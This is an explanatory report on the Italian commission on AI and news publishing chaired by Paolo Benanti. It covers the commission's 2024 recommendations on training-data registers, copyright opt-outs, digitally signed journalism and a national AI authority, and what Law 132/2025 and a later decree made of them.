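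## What did the commission recommend, and what came of it?

Benanti signed the Commission's thirty-page report on 25 March 2024, eleven weeks after he became chair. Its two boldest recommendations were a law requiring AI developers to keep a register of the copyrighted news they train on, and a national authority or agency for AI. Turrini (2024), an Italian lawyer and journalist, wrote when the report came out that she had expected more. Law 132/2025 does not require such a register, and it assigned enforcement of the AI Act to two existing agencies.

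### The hearings and Benanti's evidence

The Commission heard from seven organisations and individuals, in this order: the newspaper publishers' federation (FIEG), the journalists' union (FNSI), the Order of Journalists (the profession's official body), Google, Meta, a journalist named Fontanarosa, and Microsoft. The Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione gives a date only for the publishers' hearing, which took place in early November, under Amato. The hearings ran into January, so Microsoft's, the last, took place that month, probably after Amato resigned on the 5th. Most of the others probably took place under him.

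The publishers feared that if they lost readers to chatbots, they would lose advertising too. The union worried about journalists who mainly compile news from other sources. They make up a significant share of employed journalists. Google described a tool, available since September 2023, that let publishers keep their sites out of the training data for its chatbot, then called Bard.

On 18 January Benanti told parliament's RAI committee how the Commission's thinking was developing. According to the transcript (Commissione parlamentare vigilanza Rai, *Resoconto stenografico n. 31*, 2024), he first raised the possibility of newsrooms without journalists. The second issue was the industry's survival, because he said a democracy can have journalists only if publishers can afford to employ them. The third was the power of technology companies, which select and distribute news without the legal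 responsibilities of a publisher. He called this the elephant in the room, and said his colleagues had told him that courts were "a bit timid" about treating platforms as publishers.

Benanti also said that nobody could guarantee that all artificial content would carry a mark, but that the law could require whoever distributes it to respond quickly when an authority asks for its removal. The report later left out this suggestion.

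### A register of training material

The Commission wanted a national law requiring AI developers and others in the "value chain" to keep an updated register of the copyrighted news they used. A publisher that suspects an AI company of training a system on its articles usually cannot prove it, because only the company knows what it copied. The Commission saw this imbalance as the main obstacle to enforcing copyright.

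The AI Act requires less of companies that supply general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the draft that the Commission worked from, this could be a list of the main data collections, partly to protect trade secrets. The template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 includes a list of the web domains from which a developer copied most. A publisher may find its site on that list but will not learn which articles the developer copied.

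The Commission said that the duty to keep a register should take account of existing technology and allow a workable interval between updates, but it did not say how long the interval should be, who would inspect the registers, or what the penalty for a false entry would be. A footnote proposed extending the duty to "deployers", the AI Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system professionally. Taken literally, this would require a local newspaper that used a chatbot to write headlines to keep a register of training data it had never seen.

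Bertuzzi (2025), in *Italy plans to set up AI coordination committee*, reported that the Italian bill, by then close to final approval, imposed no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. The bill therefore excluded the register, which would have added an obligation for developers.

### Opt-outs and licences

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, even for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. For material on the open web, the opt-out should be in a form that software can read. The report's appendix mistakenly lists a negotiated payment as a further condition, but neither the directive nor the Italian law implementing it requires one.

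The Commission wanted to make this simpler with a standard phrase, modelled on the *riproduzione riservata* ("all rights reserved") that Italian newspapers print under their articles. It also recommended model contracts and collective licences, so that publishers would not each have to negotiate alone. It hoped that a clear right to refuse would create a market in licences, which makes sense, since few developers will pay for what they can copy for free. It did not want all publishers to opt out, because AI models would then get worse.

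An opt-out works only if the developer's software checks for it and complies. It cannot remove an article from a model already trained on that article, and it may not protect copies on other websites. The AI Act helps with compliance by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, wherever they train the models.

Law 132/2025 confirms that the existing rules on automated analysis apply to AI, and it makes copying that breaches them a criminal offence. This legally strengthens the opt-out, but prosecutors, like publishers, would have difficulty finding out what a developer had copied. The law also protects works made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. The Commission had left the details of that question for separate study.

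### Signing human work

Benanti reminded the RAI committee of the padlock that browsers show beside a secure web address. People had learned to look for it, and he wanted a similar symbol for work that a person had produced and taken responsibility for.

The Commission proposed a standard certificate that would let journalists sign their work digitally and any reader check the signature. It favoured blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, because it resists forgery and records the time of publication. The news agency ANSA had already tried this with its own stories. The Commission did the same with its report, which was signed with an electronic identity card and time-stamped by researchers at the Politecnico di Milano.

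Marking human work is easier than detecting AI output because publishers want readers to recognise their articles and can sign the original before anyone else has it. People who spread fakes don't want them to be recognised as fakes. Benanti told parliament that forgers could get round a watermark and that a company could move to a country with different rules. According to the report, researchers had only recently begun to offer ways of detecting AI content.

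A signature shows who published something and when, which helps expose impostors. It does not show that the content is true or that a human wrote it, since a journalist can sign an article written by ChatGPT. Benanti had asked how to guarantee that a person wrote a piece, but the Commission's certificate guarantees only that someone takes responsibility for it. The system could also make honest work by small outlets look suspicious if they never adopt it.

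European legislators focused on the technology. Under the AI Act, suppliers of generative AI must make its output detectable as artificial, and people who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must disclose it. AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Sky TG24's *AI Act 2026, legge sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) reported that the Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

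That exception covers much of what an ordinary newspaper does. Under the AI Act, an editor who checks an AI-written article and takes responsibility for it need not tell readers how it was written. The Act therefore requires less than Bartoli (2024) described in *Audizione Commissione Cultura Camera*. Speaking as head of the Order of Journalists' national council, Bartoli said that both the Act and the Italian bill would require journalism produced with AI to be transparent and traceable.

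Neither the AI Act nor Law 132/2025 makes publishers sign human work, though the Commission had asked only for the practice to be promoted.

### Paying for journalism

Under Italian copyright law, online services should pay publishers fair compensation for using their journalism, and in 2023 the communications regulator set criteria for working out the amount. The Commission thought this might extend to AI but recommended only that the government monitor developments.

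The commission was cautious for two reasons. First, an administrative court in Rome had asked the European Union's Court of Justice whether the Italian rules were compatible with EU law. Second, paying the right publisher requires working out automatically which articles contributed to a chatbot's answer, and often nobody can do this. That technical problem would remain even if the Court of Justice ruled in Italy's favour.

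The Commission was more specific about jobs, though it used the vague term "human value". As an example, it cited a reform the Department for Information and Publishing had already made to news agency funding. To get a public contract, an agency must employ journalists permanently and pay them at least the minimum in the national collective agreement. Agencies with more permanent journalists get larger contracts. This protects jobs without requiring AI companies to cooperate, but only at agencies that sell to the state.

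### One article under the proposals

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an investigation into hospital waiting lists. Under the Commission's proposals, the newspaper's software signs the text and records the time. If somebody later circulates a version with different figures, it will not match the signature. The web page also carries the standard phrase refusing AI training, so a developer that respects opt-outs does not train on the article. Another developer buys a licence and lists the article in its register, which the newspaper can check.

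Some months later, a reader asks the second developer's chatbot about waiting lists. If the system searches for documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), it can name the article and link to it. The report described this technique as a promising start. If the answer comes only from what the model learned in training, it is very difficult to trace to one article. The newspaper's signature doesn't help, because the chatbot has reworded the findings.

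At the end of 2026 the newspaper could still sign its article voluntarily, opt out and sell licences. Instead of the register, it had the developer's public summary, which might include the newspaper's web address. If the first developer had ignored the opt-out, the newspaper would find it hard to prove that the developer had copied this investigation.

### Disinformation and elections

The Commission thought AI could make disinformation worse. Generative AI can produce false stories, pictures and videos that are hard to tell from real ones, and AI can tailor content to each user's preferences, which may deepen political divisions. Some witnesses said, however, that algorithms could help moderators find false content. Journalists who rely on AI often cannot see how a system reached its result or whether its training material was reliable.

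Much of the report's evidence here is about public opinion. In a January 2024 survey by the polling company BVA Doxa, 87% of Italian adults thought AI could help create false news that was harder to detect, and 65% thought it could help check the quality of information, so at least half believed both. The survey did not measure how much disinformation AI had produced or whether it had changed anyone's vote.

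With European elections due that June, the executive summary called for platforms to adopt effective policies against manipulated text, audio and video. Turrini's disappointment is easiest to share on this point, because the rest of the report does not develop the request or say what an effective policy would contain.

One reason the recommendations were so modest was legal. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess and reduce risks to elections. The report quotes a passage under which member states should not add national requirements on matters the Act covers. Italy could therefore ask platforms to do more but would have struggled to compel them. This may also be why Benanti's suggestion about removal deadlines disappeared.

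Law 132/2025 created a criminal offence for deepfakes. It applies to anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices without consent, in a way that could deceive others. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The offence protects individuals, so it does not cover an invented story that harms nobody in particular. The Commission had described the danger of deepfakes but had not proposed a new crime.

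### An authority for AI

The Commission said none of its proposals could work without a national authority or agency for AI. It urged the government to name one before the AI Act required it, as Spain had done. The new body would coordinate existing regulators, help publishers adopt AI and fund trial projects. It would need strong expertise in the "hard sciences" to understand the technology and keep up with it.

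The report left open whether this body should be an authority or an agency. In Italy, independent authorities, such as the one for data protection, stand outside the government, while agencies usually answer to it. The Commission quoted a draft passage of the AI Act saying that national authorities should use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". But the Spanish agency it took as a model is attached to a ministry, so the Commission probably did not consider full separation from government essential.

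In September 2024, opposition senators proposed a fully independent authority in Genoa (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*). Its three members would be drawn by lot from a list of qualified applicants and serve a single five-year term. Nobody who had held elected political office in the previous five years could join.

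The government preferred to use existing bodies. Under Article 20 of Law 132/2025, AgID approves the organisations that certify AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to a decree on their powers on 10 June 2026. It became Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October and took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The decree mainly covers these powers and the use of AI in education, neither of which has much to do with publishing.

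In July Numerico (2026), a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre university, criticised the draft before a parliamentary committee in *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*. Numerico argued that AgID and ACN lack the independence from the government that the AI Act requires. They will have to check public administrations and the executive, on which their composition depends. Numerico also expected that splitting the work between two agencies would cause delays and give companies grounds to challenge penalties in court, and argued that a single independent agency would have been better.

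Defending the decrees in June, undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano said that they put the European regulation into effect and came from constant dialogue with the EU, and that Italy was the first nation with a comprehensive AI law of its own (Briotti, 2026, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*). His defence did not address the complaint about independence, which Numerico made six weeks later. The government could argue that the AI Act requires authorities to act independently but not to sit outside the executive. Even so, an agency whose leaders depend on ministers will find it awkward to penalise a ministry.

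Money is a more immediate problem for the kind of body the Commission wanted. The draft required the administrations involved to use their existing staff and funds. When the cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August, the headline of Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026) included €100 million for training teachers. AgID and ACN will also need people who can examine a large model, and they are expensive to hire.

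### The Commission after its report

The most direct claim that the report influenced the law comes from Barachini, who told reporters in 2024 that the report had gone into the AI bill then before the Senate. According to Adnkronos, he mentioned copyright, transparency about AI content and the deepfake offence. The first two are themes of the report, but it did not propose the offence, and the law as passed leaves the labelling of AI content to the AI Act. Barachini also had an interest in showing that his experts had been useful, so his remark is weak evidence without drafting papers that trace a clause to the Commission.

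Before the European elections of June 2024, Benanti called the report a first, interim one that politicians could turn into guidelines and action. He said the Commission had not finished its work and had more hearings planned. No second report has come to light, nor has any announcement that the government has dissolved the Commission.
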